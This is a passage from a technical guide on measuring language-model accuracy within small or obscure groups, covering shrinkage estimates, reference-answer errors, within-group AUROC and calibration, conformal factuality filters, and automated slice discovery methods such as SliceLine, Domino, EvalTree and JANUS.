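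When an estimate for one group borrows from other groups, the extra information used can matter more than the borrowing itself. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers each. Estimating each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pulling the estimates towards a common average barely reduced it. Their best method reduced the error to 5.9 points by also using how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which benchmark each task came from.

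Borrowing is risky when a group really is unusual. In the simplest version of the method that Kawano and colleagues build on, the estimate for a group is

γ × observed accuracy + (1 − γ) × accuracy predicted from other groups, where γ = s² / (s² + d)

Here s² is the variance of the groups' true accuracies around the prediction, and d is the sampling variance of the group's observed accuracy. Suppose the accuracy predicted from other groups is 90%, and true accuracies typically differ from the prediction by 10 points. If the model gets 4 of 10 questions in a group right, γ is 0.29 and the estimate is 75%. If it gets 40 of 100 right, γ is 0.81 and the estimate is 50%. If the group's true accuracy is 40%, the estimate from 10 questions would make a severe failure look like a moderate weakness.

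This could have happened with Claude 3 Opus, which answered 69.3% of science questions correctly for the less educated Iranian user in the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. If the effects of education and country had been additive, the results for the other three users would have predicted about 92%. A regression with few questions per user would have pulled the estimate for this user towards 92%.

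*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) used simulated school test scores to test a method that pulls every group's estimate towards the overall average. For groups of 11 to 30 students, the method's average error was 4.5 points when the groups were similar and 8.7 when they differed. A method that borrows mainly from similar groups had an average error of 7.8 points when the groups differed. For groups of three or fewer students, pulling towards the overall average worked much better, but the simulation had set those groups' true averages close to the overall average. An evaluator can't assume this about a group of questions chosen because the model may fail on them.

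Evaluators should therefore publish the raw count and its Wilson interval next to any smoothed estimate. If the two differ a lot, the group needs more questions.

### Wrong reference answers

A larger sample does not correct wrong reference answers, and these are likely to be more common for obscure subjects, which fewer sources cover. Let e be the share of a group's questions with a wrong reference answer, a the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m the share of wrongly referenced questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Its measured accuracy is then

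(1 − e) × a + e × m

Suppose a model gives the true answer to 90% of questions in every group and never repeats a reference error. If 2% of the reference answers about famous people and 20% of those about obscure people are wrong, the model scores 88% on famous people and 72% on obscure ones. The 16-point gap comes entirely from errors in the reference answers. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 80% on obscure people.

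Wrong reference answers can also make the measured accuracy too high. If the evaluator took the reference answers from a website that was in the model's training data, the model may have learned the same mistakes. With a = 60%, e = 20% and m = 80%, the measured accuracy is 64%, but the true accuracy is at most 52%.

When a model or probe judges claims as true or false, a wrong label makes a right verdict count as wrong and a wrong verdict count as right. If label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, where a is now the true accuracy on all claims. Wrong labels therefore pull every score towards 50%. With 20% of the labels wrong, a probe that gets only 5% of negated claims right would appear to get 23% right, which understates how consistently it reverses them.

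Automatic grading adds errors of its own. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grading model because it agreed with human graders more than three alternatives did. But agreement on the whole test is another average, and it could be lower for unusual names or old units of measurement. An audit can catch grading and reference errors together:

1. Draw random samples of the answers marked correct and of those marked wrong. In a group of 30, check every answer.
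2. Have someone look up each fact without seeing the reference answer or the model's answer, in a source that does not copy from the one behind the reference.
3. Compare the model's answer with what that person found, and have a second person settle doubtful cases.
4. Remove ambiguous questions whether or not the model got them right.
5. Audit the comparison group in the same way, since correcting only the rare group would make the gap look smaller than it is.

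Suppose the grader marks 120 of 300 answers about obscure people correct and 180 wrong. The auditors check 40 of the 120 and find that 2 are wrong, which suggests that 6 of the 120 are wrong. They check 60 of the 180 and find that 12 are correct, which suggests that 36 of the 180 are correct. The corrected number of right answers is 120 − 6 + 36 = 150, so the accuracy is 50% instead of 40%. Checking only the answers marked wrong would have given 52%, because that kind of audit can only raise a score.

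This calculation is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Kawano and colleagues also use. That method takes a quick measurement of every item and corrects the average with careful measurements of a random sample. The corrected score of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 6 if the auditors had checked all 300 answers.

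## Choosing measures and thresholds that hold within each group

A probe's AUROC, its threshold and the reliability of its flags can all look good overall but be badly wrong for one group. An evaluator who checks them only on the whole test can therefore reach the wrong conclusion, even when every group has plenty of well-labelled questions.

### When a probe recognises only the subject

Recall the probe that scores every geography statement (90 of 100 are true) above every medical one (10 of 100 are true). Its AUROC is 0.50 within each subject but 0.90 overall, as a count of the pairs shows:

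| True statement | False statement | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Medicine | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Geography | Geography | 900 | 450 |
| Medicine | Medicine | 900 | 450 |
| Medicine | Geography | 100 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 9,000 |

If two groups are the same size and the shares of true statements in them are q and 1 − q, a probe that scores every statement in the first group above every statement in the second, but doesn't separate true from false within either group, has a pooled AUROC of q.

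Real detectors get part of their AUROC this way. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) studied probes that predict, before a model answers a question, whether its answer will be correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the output of a small text model that saw only the question. This classifier had no information about Llama-3-8B, the model whose errors it was predicting, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. This was partly because Llama knew some subjects better than others, and partly because a model can often guess the answer to a question with only two options.

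On one of these sets, ParaRel, they also split the questions so that no subject appeared in both the training and the test data:

| AUROC on ParaRel | Same subjects in training and test | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the question | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Llama's confidence when told to answer in one word | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The probe looks far better than the model's plain confidence when the training and test questions share subjects, but slightly worse when the test subjects are new. Part of the probe's drop may have another cause, because the new split also tests it on subjects it was not trained on. Calculating the AUROC within each subject, with the training data unchanged, would separate the two effects.

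Within-group AUROC compares true statements only with false statements from the same group. The evaluator can report it for each group and average it over groups. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) treats each question as a group made up of several answers. One detector, HARP, did noticeably worse within questions than overall on TruthfulQA, but the two scores were much closer on TyDiQA-GP.

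An easier check, which requires no group labels, is to compare a detector with a baseline that uses only the text. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports the gap between the two for every detector with an AUROC above 0.85. One detector beat chance on two tests but did worse than this baseline, so surface wording may explain its apparent success.

The pooled AUROC is still the right measure for some purposes. A fact-checker who reads the 100 least trustworthy claims each day, whatever their subject, benefits from knowing that most of the medical claims are false. That benefit disappears if the medical claims become more accurate.

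### When one threshold does not fit every group

A probe can rank statements well within a group and still make many errors there, because its threshold is wrong for that group. Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for false statements and on 2 for true ones. Its AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 1.28 accepts 10% of false statements. In a rare group, all the scores are 1.5 higher, perhaps because the statements are in another language. The ranking within the group is the same, but the threshold now accepts 59% of the false statements:

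| | Other statements | Rare group, scores 1.5 higher | Rare group, scores 1.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False statements accepted | 10% | 59% | 0.3% |
| True statements accepted | 76% | 99% | 22% |

If the group with higher scores makes up 5% of both the true and the false statements, the pooled AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.91, and the share of all false statements that the probe accepts rises from 10% to 12%. Neither change would worry most evaluators.

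Raising the threshold to 2.78 for the rare group would solve the problem. To find the problem, the evaluator has to calculate what share of true statements and what share of false statements the system accepts in each group, at the threshold it will use.

### When lies are rare

Suppose a lie detector flags 90% of lies and 10% of honest statements. If half the statements in a test are lies, 90% of the detector's flags are correct. If only one in a hundred is a lie, 10,000 statements include 100 lies and 9,900 honest statements. The detector flags 90 of the lies and 990 of the honest statements, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

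If π is the share of lies (the base rate), t the share of lies flagged and f the share of honest statements flagged, the share of correct flags is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

AUROC does not depend on π, the share of statements that are lies, so it does not show how often flags are wrong when lies are rare. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, the detector can flag at most 0.9% of honest statements for half of its flags to be correct.

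Base rates can differ widely between groups. In *HalluScan* (2026), 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions were hallucinations, compared with 74% for open-domain questions and 93% for TruthfulQA. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.932 on the commonsense questions, but only five of those 200 answers were hallucinations, so the result depends entirely on how the detector ranked those five against the other 195.

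If a detector catches the same share of lies and wrongly flags the same share of honest statements in two groups, its flags will be less reliable in the group where lies are rarer. Changing the thresholds to make the flags equally reliable would make those shares differ between the groups, so the evaluator has to choose which measure to equalise. The reliability of flags matters most if people will be accused on the basis of a flag, while the share of lies caught matters more if the main danger is missing a lie.

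### Calibration within groups

Many systems report a confidence with each claim instead of accepting or rejecting it. A system is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are true. A system can be calibrated on average but not within a particular group. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 1,000 claims, 950 about familiar subjects and 50 about obscure people. If 780 of the claims about familiar subjects and 20 of those about obscure people are true, the model is calibrated overall, because 800 of the 1,000 claims are true. But only 40% of its claims about obscure people are true, so its confidence in them is twice as high as it should be.

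If groups do not overlap, a developer can calibrate each one separately. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in many overlapping groups at once, such as obscure people, women and obscure women. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, define the error for a group g as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, taken over the confidence levels that occur in it. A system is multicalibrated at level α if, for every listed group,

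error in g < α / (share of claims in g)

This definition allows more error in smaller groups. A group with 1% of the claims may have 100 times the squared error allowed for the whole set, so its typical gap may be ten times as large. An evaluator concerned about rare groups should therefore ask for each group's error, not just a finding that the system is multicalibrated.

Liu and Wu tested two ways to achieve multicalibration. The first repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by the number of claims in it, and shifts the confidence of those claims by their average error. In the example above, it would lower the confidence for the 50 claims about obscure people from 80% to 40%. The second fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a claim is true from the system's original score and the groups the claim belongs to.

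They tested these methods on biographies of 8,541 people, written by two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used Wikidata attributes, alone and in pairs, to define 77 overlapping groups. For Llama's biographies, they scored each claim by how often it recurred in other biographies that the model wrote of the same person. After an ordinary logistic regression on this score, the squared error was 0.00022 overall and 0.058 in the worst group, which correspond to typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 1.5 and 24 percentage points. Adding group membership to the regression reduced the worst group's gap to about 8 points and slightly improved the overall result.

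Chance makes the worst of 77 groups look worse than it is, but it affects both regressions, so it can't explain why the second did so much better on the same biographies.

An evaluator needs both calibration and AUROC for each group, because a well-calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. If 40% of the claims about obscure people are true, a system that gives every one of them 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated for that group, but its AUROC there is 0.50.

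### Conformal factuality

Conformal factuality removes unreliable claims from a model's answer so that what remains is free of errors at a promised rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed it from conformal prediction, a general method for attaching guarantees to the output of any model. To promise that 90% of answers will contain no false claim, a developer would:

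1. Collect answers to a set of calibration questions, say 99, and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's best method has the model answer the question five more times and counts how many of the new answers include the claim.
3. Check which claims are true, and find each answer's safe threshold, the lowest score at which all the remaining claims are true.
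4. Sort the 99 safe thresholds and take the 90th smallest. With n questions and a permitted error rate of α, this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In every new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold.

Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the one scored 3 is false. The safe threshold is just above 3, so the filter also deletes the true claim scored 1.

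The guarantee holds because the new question's safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, provided the question comes from the same source as the 99 others. The threshold therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the others. Poor scores don't break the guarantee, but they make the filter delete more.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sources, checking the claims by hand. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter deleted around half the claims. It reduced the biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a little-known political activist, to his birth and death years, nationality, activism and home region. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about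 15 points. On maths problems, deleting only about a tenth of the steps produced a similar gain.

### Why the promise holds only on average

The argument about ranks applies to a question drawn at random from the whole mix. Suppose 5% of the questions are about obscure people, and the filtered answers to them are free of errors only 40% of the time. The overall 90% guarantee still holds if the filtered answers to the other questions are free of errors 92.6% of the time. A single threshold tends to be too low for hard groups and higher than necessary for easy ones.

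Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replace the single threshold with a formula that depends on the question. They fit it by quantile regression, which penalises thresholds that are too low more than ones that are too high. If s is an answer's safe threshold and g is the threshold from the formula, the penalty is

(1 − α)(s − g) if s is larger than g, and α(g − s) otherwise

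For a guarantee of 90%, the fit penalizes a threshold that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best fit is high enough for 90% of answers. If the formula has a term for each group, this holds within every group, including overlapping ones. To make the guarantee exact, the method also includes the new question in the fit, tries possible values for its unknown safe threshold, and adds a small random adjustment.

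Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write biographies of 8,516 people on Wikipedia and compared the results by monthly page views. When they used a single threshold, the error rate varied with the subject's popularity. Their formula held it close to the 10% target for every group, including pages with fewer than 100 views, by keeping fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones.

The guarantee in this test was weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's because an answer could contain up to three false claims and still count as a success. Cherian and colleagues relaxed it because the claim scores were so poor that guaranteeing zero errors would have meant deleting too many claims.

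### How much the filter deletes

On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues promised zero unsupported claims in 90% of answers. Their filter kept an average of 24% of the claims. Learning the best combination of four claim scores raised that average to 39%.

They also tried varying the promised chance that an answer is free of errors, so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, promising 90% required deleting almost the whole answer, while promising 63% preserved nearly all of it. The promised rates ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual rates. Readers can therefore trust the stated rate, but 63% may be too low for medical advice.

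Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object to varying the guarantee in this way for high-stakes uses. They keep it fixed and calculate a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration answers. Their method combines three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true. It then adds claims from most to least probable, as long as the product of their probabilities stays at or above the threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70 and a threshold of 0.80, it keeps the first three claims, because the product of their probabilities is 0.92 and including the fourth would lower it to 0.65.

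Noh and colleagues compared the methods on biographies, with a promise that 80% of answers would contain no false claim:

| Page views | Error-free answers with one threshold | Claims kept with one threshold | Claims kept, Cherian and colleagues | Claims kept, Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 3% | 18% | 36% |
| Medium | 84% | 2% | 19% | 46% |
| High | 85% | 2% | 20% | 51% |

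The single threshold met the target overall, at 81%, but missed it for the least-viewed people. It also removed nearly all the claims, far more than in Mohri and Hashimoto's small test with GPT-4. Noh and colleagues' method came close to the target in most groups and kept many more claims. Some of that advantage comes from using three large models to score the claims, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of separate thresholds.

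The method removed many more claims under stricter guarantees. It kept 43% of the claims in biographies at a guarantee of 80%, 25% at 90% and 13% at 95%. For medical answers, it kept 71%, 50% and 30% at the same levels.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success in all these tests. A developer could meet any promised rate of error-free answers about obscure people by deleting every claim about them. The rate of error-free answers in a group is therefore informative only alongside the share of claims kept in that group.

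### Promising one correct answer

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) describes another conditional method, with a different guarantee. The method samples several answers to a question and returns a set that should contain at least one correct answer. A second model scores the answers, and the threshold for including one is looser when the question appears harder, so harder questions tend to get larger sets.

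They tested it on simulated data, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on trivia questions (TriviaQA). The table gives the share of sets with a correct answer for a single threshold and for the more cautious of their two main versions:

| Test and promised rate | One threshold, all questions | One threshold, worst group | Ye and colleagues, all questions | Ye and colleagues, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
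| Simulated, 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K, 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 88.8% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 76.3% |

The gains in the worst group were large, and the average set size changed little. It fell slightly on the first two tests and rose from 1.4 to 1.7 answers on TriviaQA. But simpler methods did nearly as well on the real questions. On GSM8K, returning only the top-scored answer gave 86.5% in the worst group. On TriviaQA, a threshold that varied with difficulty but had no conformal correction also reached 76.3%.

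The other version shortens the sets by dropping some answers that passed the threshold, and the proof covers only the full sets. This version did no better than a single threshold in TriviaQA's worst group (65.4%) and fell below the promised level overall (76.2%).

### Unknown groups and small groups

One objection to all these methods is that the system must identify a question's group when it answers. Measuring a probe's AUROC on questions about obscure people requires group labels only for the test, but applying a separate threshold to those questions requires the system to recognise them in use. This is easy for some groups, since a program can detect the language or look up page views. Ye and colleagues avoid labels by estimating difficulty from the sampled answers. On TriviaQA, they classed a question as hard if its answers varied a lot or scored poorly, with a cutoff that put about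 7.5% of the calibration questions in the hard group.

Difficulty measured this way can't replace the groups that the evaluator cares about. If a model gives the same wrong answer about an obscure chemist every time and the scoring model accepts it, the question looks easy. Similarly, if a classifier assigns the groups and sometimes gets them wrong, the guarantee holds for the questions it labels as being about obscure people, which may leave out questions about the most obscure people.

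The other main objection is that a small group provides little data for setting a threshold. A promise of 90% requires at least nine calibration answers from the group, and a promise of 95% requires at least 19. With fewer, the rank in step 4 exceeds the number of answers, and the only safe course is to delete everything. Even with nine answers, the threshold is very uncertain. The 90% promise holds on average over all the sets of nine that the developer might have drawn, but one set in 40 would give a threshold with a true rate below 66%. With 99 answers, that figure is about 83%.

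Developers can reduce this problem by using data from similar groups, as they can when estimating accuracy for small groups. Only 1.5% of Cherian and colleagues' biographies were about people with fewer than 100 page views, or about 88 of the 5,890 used for calibration. The researchers fitted a smooth curve relating the threshold to page views rather than setting a separate threshold for these people, so biographies of slightly better-known people also influenced their threshold. The error rate for the least-viewed people was close to the target, but the formal guarantee covers only averages weighted by curves of the same type, not that group by itself.

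Separate thresholds protect against a change in the mix of groups. If questions about obscure people go from 3% to 20% of the total, the promise still holds for each group, provided the questions within each group stay the same. It can fail if those questions become harder. Noh and colleagues simulated this by calibrating on easy medical questions and testing on hard ones. The promised share of error-free answers was 80%, but the actual share fell to between 65% and 77% in the three groups. They then resampled the calibration questions to resemble the new ones, which raised the shares to between 75% and 84%. This correction requires a sample of the new questions but no new fact-checking, so a developer can repeat it whenever the questions change.

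## Searching for failing groups that nobody has labelled

Separate thresholds and calibration help only with groups that somebody has thought to list. Slice discovery is the automated search for the others. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the task as finding a set of examples S for which

average error in S > average error on the whole test + ε

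where ε is a margin that the evaluator chooses. S should also be as coherent as possible, meaning that a person can easily describe what its members have in common. Without that condition the task would be trivial, because the set of all wrong answers has an error rate of 100%. In the running example, the 30 claims about obscure people have an error rate of 60%, compared with 5.7% for all 1,000 claims. They would meet the definition with any margin up to 54 points, but a program first has to find them.

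### Combinations of recorded properties

If the test records properties of each question, such as its topic or length, a program can search their combinations. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) checks properties individually, then in pairs (such as negated claims about dates), then in triples, and so on. A combination can't contain more questions or more errors than any of its parts. If there are too few negated claims, the program can therefore skip every combination that includes negation and still be certain to find the highest-scoring groups. This shortcut is unnecessary when the list of properties is short, and *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) leaves it out.

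For a group with share w of the questions and error rate r, on a test with overall error rate e, the score is

α(r/e − 1) − (1 − α)(1/w − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate, the second penalises small groups, and α sets the balance between them. SliceLine reports only groups with a positive score. For the claims about obscure people, r/e is 10.5 and 1/w is 33.3, so the score is positive only if α is above 0.77. With α at 0.5, no group can score above zero, because it would have to contain more than 100% of the errors.

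By default, SliceLine also ignores groups with fewer than 32 questions or less than 1% of the test, which would exclude these 30 claims. An evaluator looking for rare groups has to raise α and lower the minimum size, and both changes make the search return more groups that look bad by chance.

### Clusters of similar examples

When nobody has recorded the relevant property, a program can look for examples that a neural network represents similarly. Plain k-means clustering picked out the chest X-rays without drains, but Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found in *No Subclass Left Behind* that it often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones.

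GEORGE relies on the activations of the model under test. A model's verdict depends only on its activations, so if its accuracy differs greatly between two kinds of true claim, their activations must differ to some degree. For each correct answer, GEORGE takes the examples with that answer, compresses their activations into fewer dimensions and chooses the number of clusters that gives the best separation. It then splits the clusters further to catch small ones and discards splits that look spurious. Simply asking for many clusters made the model's performance on the worst one look too poor.

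Sohoni and colleagues tested it on image tasks with known failing groups, which the program did not see:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster found | Worst actual group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Blond or dark hair | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Digit below five or not | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

In the first two tasks, the clusters revealed a serious failure but made it look less severe than it was, because they mixed the failing group with other images. The cluster that best matched blond men contained about 88% of them, but blond men made up only about 14% of the cluster.

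GEORGE also found a group that was not among the labelled groups it had to recover. In 70% of runs on photographs of skin lesions, it separated out benign lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The model's AUROC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 for the biopsied lesions.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate, general-purpose model that represents images and text in the same space. It fits a mixture of bell curves to these representations, and each cluster also has its own typical correct answer and typical verdict. This favours clusters with one kind of error, such as false claims accepted as true. To describe a cluster, Domino averages its members' representations, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the closest of thousands of candidate phrases.

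Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 pairs of a dataset and a model, each with a known failing group. It found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare groups in ordinary photographs, its first description of the group was correct 35% of the time. Yu and colleagues later did better by linking each example to its nearest neighbours and searching for a set with many errors and many internal links. On rare groups, an average of 61% of the ten examples their method ranked highest belonged to the failing group, compared with 53% for Domino.

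The general-purpose representations beat the tested model's own activations by nearly 15 points on photographs, but by much less when the model was relying on a misleading cue. Trying both therefore makes sense if the activations are available. Domino needs only the model's outputs, so outside evaluators can use it too.

Because Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known groups, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no failing group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security.

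### A tree of skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, search language benchmarks directly. Their program works in five steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills lie close together.
3. The program splits the questions into between two and ten clusters, splits each cluster again, and continues until it reaches single questions.
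4. Working upwards, a language model summarises the skills in each branch.
5. Starting from the top, the program tests whether accuracy in each branch is significantly below a threshold the evaluator has chosen. It reports a branch only if every sub-branch with at least 20 questions is also below the threshold.

The last rule keeps the descriptions specific. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, the program looks further down the tree instead of reporting "algebra" as the weakness.

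To measure how well this works, Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses in the simulated results of an imaginary model on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The model had a 70% chance of solving an ordinary problem, and each planted weakness that a problem tested multiplied that chance by 0.2. They compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 failures and 50 successes and asks for the likely weaknesses, while QualEval sorts questions into a single flat list of skills. Each method reported ten weaknesses:

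| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 35% | 100% | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% | 0.75 |

Precision is the average share of problems under a reported weakness that test a planted one. Recall is the average share of problems under a planted weakness that the report covers, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The earlier methods covered nearly everything by naming broad areas. EvalTree was more specific and cheaper to run. For 20 weaknesses, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree, and QualEval about 8 times as much.

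Training on 128 new problems aimed at the weaknesses it found raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH from 48.7% to 52.4%. This gain was 2.5 times as large as the gain from training on general mathematics problems.

For factual questions, the first step needs changing, because a description without specific content would group questions about the birth dates of famous and obscure people together under "recalling a birth date". The evaluator would have to ask the language model to include in the description how well known the subject is, or how the question is worded.

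A weak branch can also reveal a problem with the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low in a branch about sensitive communication. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters often preferred models that complied over models that refused.

### Labelling a suspected group with fewer labels

Sometimes an evaluator has a few examples of a failure and wants to find the rest of the group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. The model may be treating cold places as northern ones.

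In active slice discovery, a person labels a few examples as inside or outside the suspected group, and a classifier learns from them. The person then labels the examples the classifier is least certain about, and the classifier is retrained after each round. Zhang and colleagues tried this on online comments, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. For the group of comments that readers had marked "disagree", the best classifier identified membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. For several groups, 2–10% of the labels were enough to match the accuracy of labelling everything.

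The savings depended on the group and the classifier. A simple linear classifier learned to recognise comments about women or Christians from a few hundred labels, but with fewer than 1,000 labels it barely improved on the "disagree" and "sad" groups. The study did not test factual questions. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a rare group, as it was for enlarged hearts.

### Why the worst group found looks too bad

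A search that examines many groups and reports the worst will usually exaggerate how badly the model does on that group, for the same reason that worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups grows. If the model is equally accurate on every group, the gap between the lowest-scoring group and the overall average should shrink to about zero on new questions.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) found a drop of this kind in real data in *Measurement Under Selection*. On LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents, one property was associated with an error rate 36 points lower in the half of the data they searched. In the other half, the difference was 5 points.

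*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that guards against such false alarms by reporting a group only if the gap is both statistically significant and large compared with the spread of the errors. The program also adjusts for the number of tests as it searches. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely in SliceLine because it sets a minimum group size and because people inspect the few groups it reports. But inspection is a weak safeguard, since people can easily think of a reason for a model to fail on almost any group.

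A permutation test measures how surprising a gap is. It shuffles the labels that mark which questions belong to the group and counts how often the shuffled group shows a gap at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then corrects for testing many groups by limiting the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. With L groups and a limit of q:

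1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th p-value is no more than q × r / L.
3. Report the first r groups.

Suppose there are ten groups, the limit is 10%, and the smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.025 and 0.028, with the rest above 0.1. The third is below its cutoff of 0.03, so the procedure reports all three groups, even though the second is above its cutoff of 0.02. L has to include every group the search examined, even those that looked fine.

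### Testing patterns against decoys

Repantis and colleagues built JANUS, a procedure for deciding which error patterns are worth reporting. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties that the evaluator fixes before looking at the errors, and it randomly splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.

1. On the discovery set, calculate the gap in error rates between questions with and without each property.
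2. Make decoys by repeatedly picking a property and shuffling its labels across the questions, keeping the number of yes labels the same. Any gap for a decoy is due to chance.
3. For a possible cutoff, count the real properties (R) and the decoys (D) with gaps at least that large in either direction. With L properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings is (L/K) × D/R.
4. Use the lowest cutoff at which this estimate is no more than 10%.
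5. Report a property that passes only if its gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

Suppose there are ten properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and eight decoys exceed a cutoff. The estimate is then (10/200) × 8/6, or about 7%, so the cutoff is acceptable.

In a controlled test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find renewal codes in documents made up of linked tables. Some questions required a long chain of lookups, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code, while in others one table linked the project directly to the code. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six patterns:

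| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Gap, discovery set | Gap, holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
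| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six involve long chains, so they probably reflect one weakness. In several errors, the model gave the vendor or subsidiary instead of continuing to the code. Repantis and colleagues deliberately built the long chains into the test, so the result shows that JANUS can recover a large, known failure, but not that it can discover an unknown one.

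They also tested the model on samples from two public benchmarks. It answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2. JANUS confirmed no patterns on either benchmark. SliceLine analyzed the same answers and found groups with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2.

The errors may still have followed a pattern, because the samples were too small to reveal moderate gaps. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of the same sizes, each with one real pattern. JANUS confirmed the pattern at most 1% of the time when the true gap was 5 points, and between 4% and 10% of the time when it was 15 points. To confirm it 80% of the time, JANUS needed a gap of about 36 points with the sample sizes of the controlled test and MuSiQue, and about 46 points with that of LongBench v2.

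Rare groups would be even harder to find, since half the simulated questions had the property. The controlled test also required at least eight questions with each property in each half of the data, and a group that makes up 3% of the questions would have only two or three.

Standard permutation tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 10%, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS and none on the public benchmarks. This standard method also produced fewer false reports. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, it reported at least one pattern in about 1.5% of runs for each test. JANUS did so in 3.3% of runs for the controlled test, 2.6% for MuSiQue and 8.5% for LongBench v2. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's LongBench v2 figure to about 4%. An evaluator can therefore skip the decoys and keep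 the fixed list and the holdout set.

### Testing found groups on fresh questions

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, search for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another, such as archaic spelling, and describe this as a way of discovering hypotheses. An evaluator can treat the results of any such search in the same way:

1. Set aside a random part of the test before anyone looks at the errors.
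2. Search the rest with several methods.
3. Turn each promising group into a rule that someone can apply without knowing whether the model was right. Merge groups that largely overlap.
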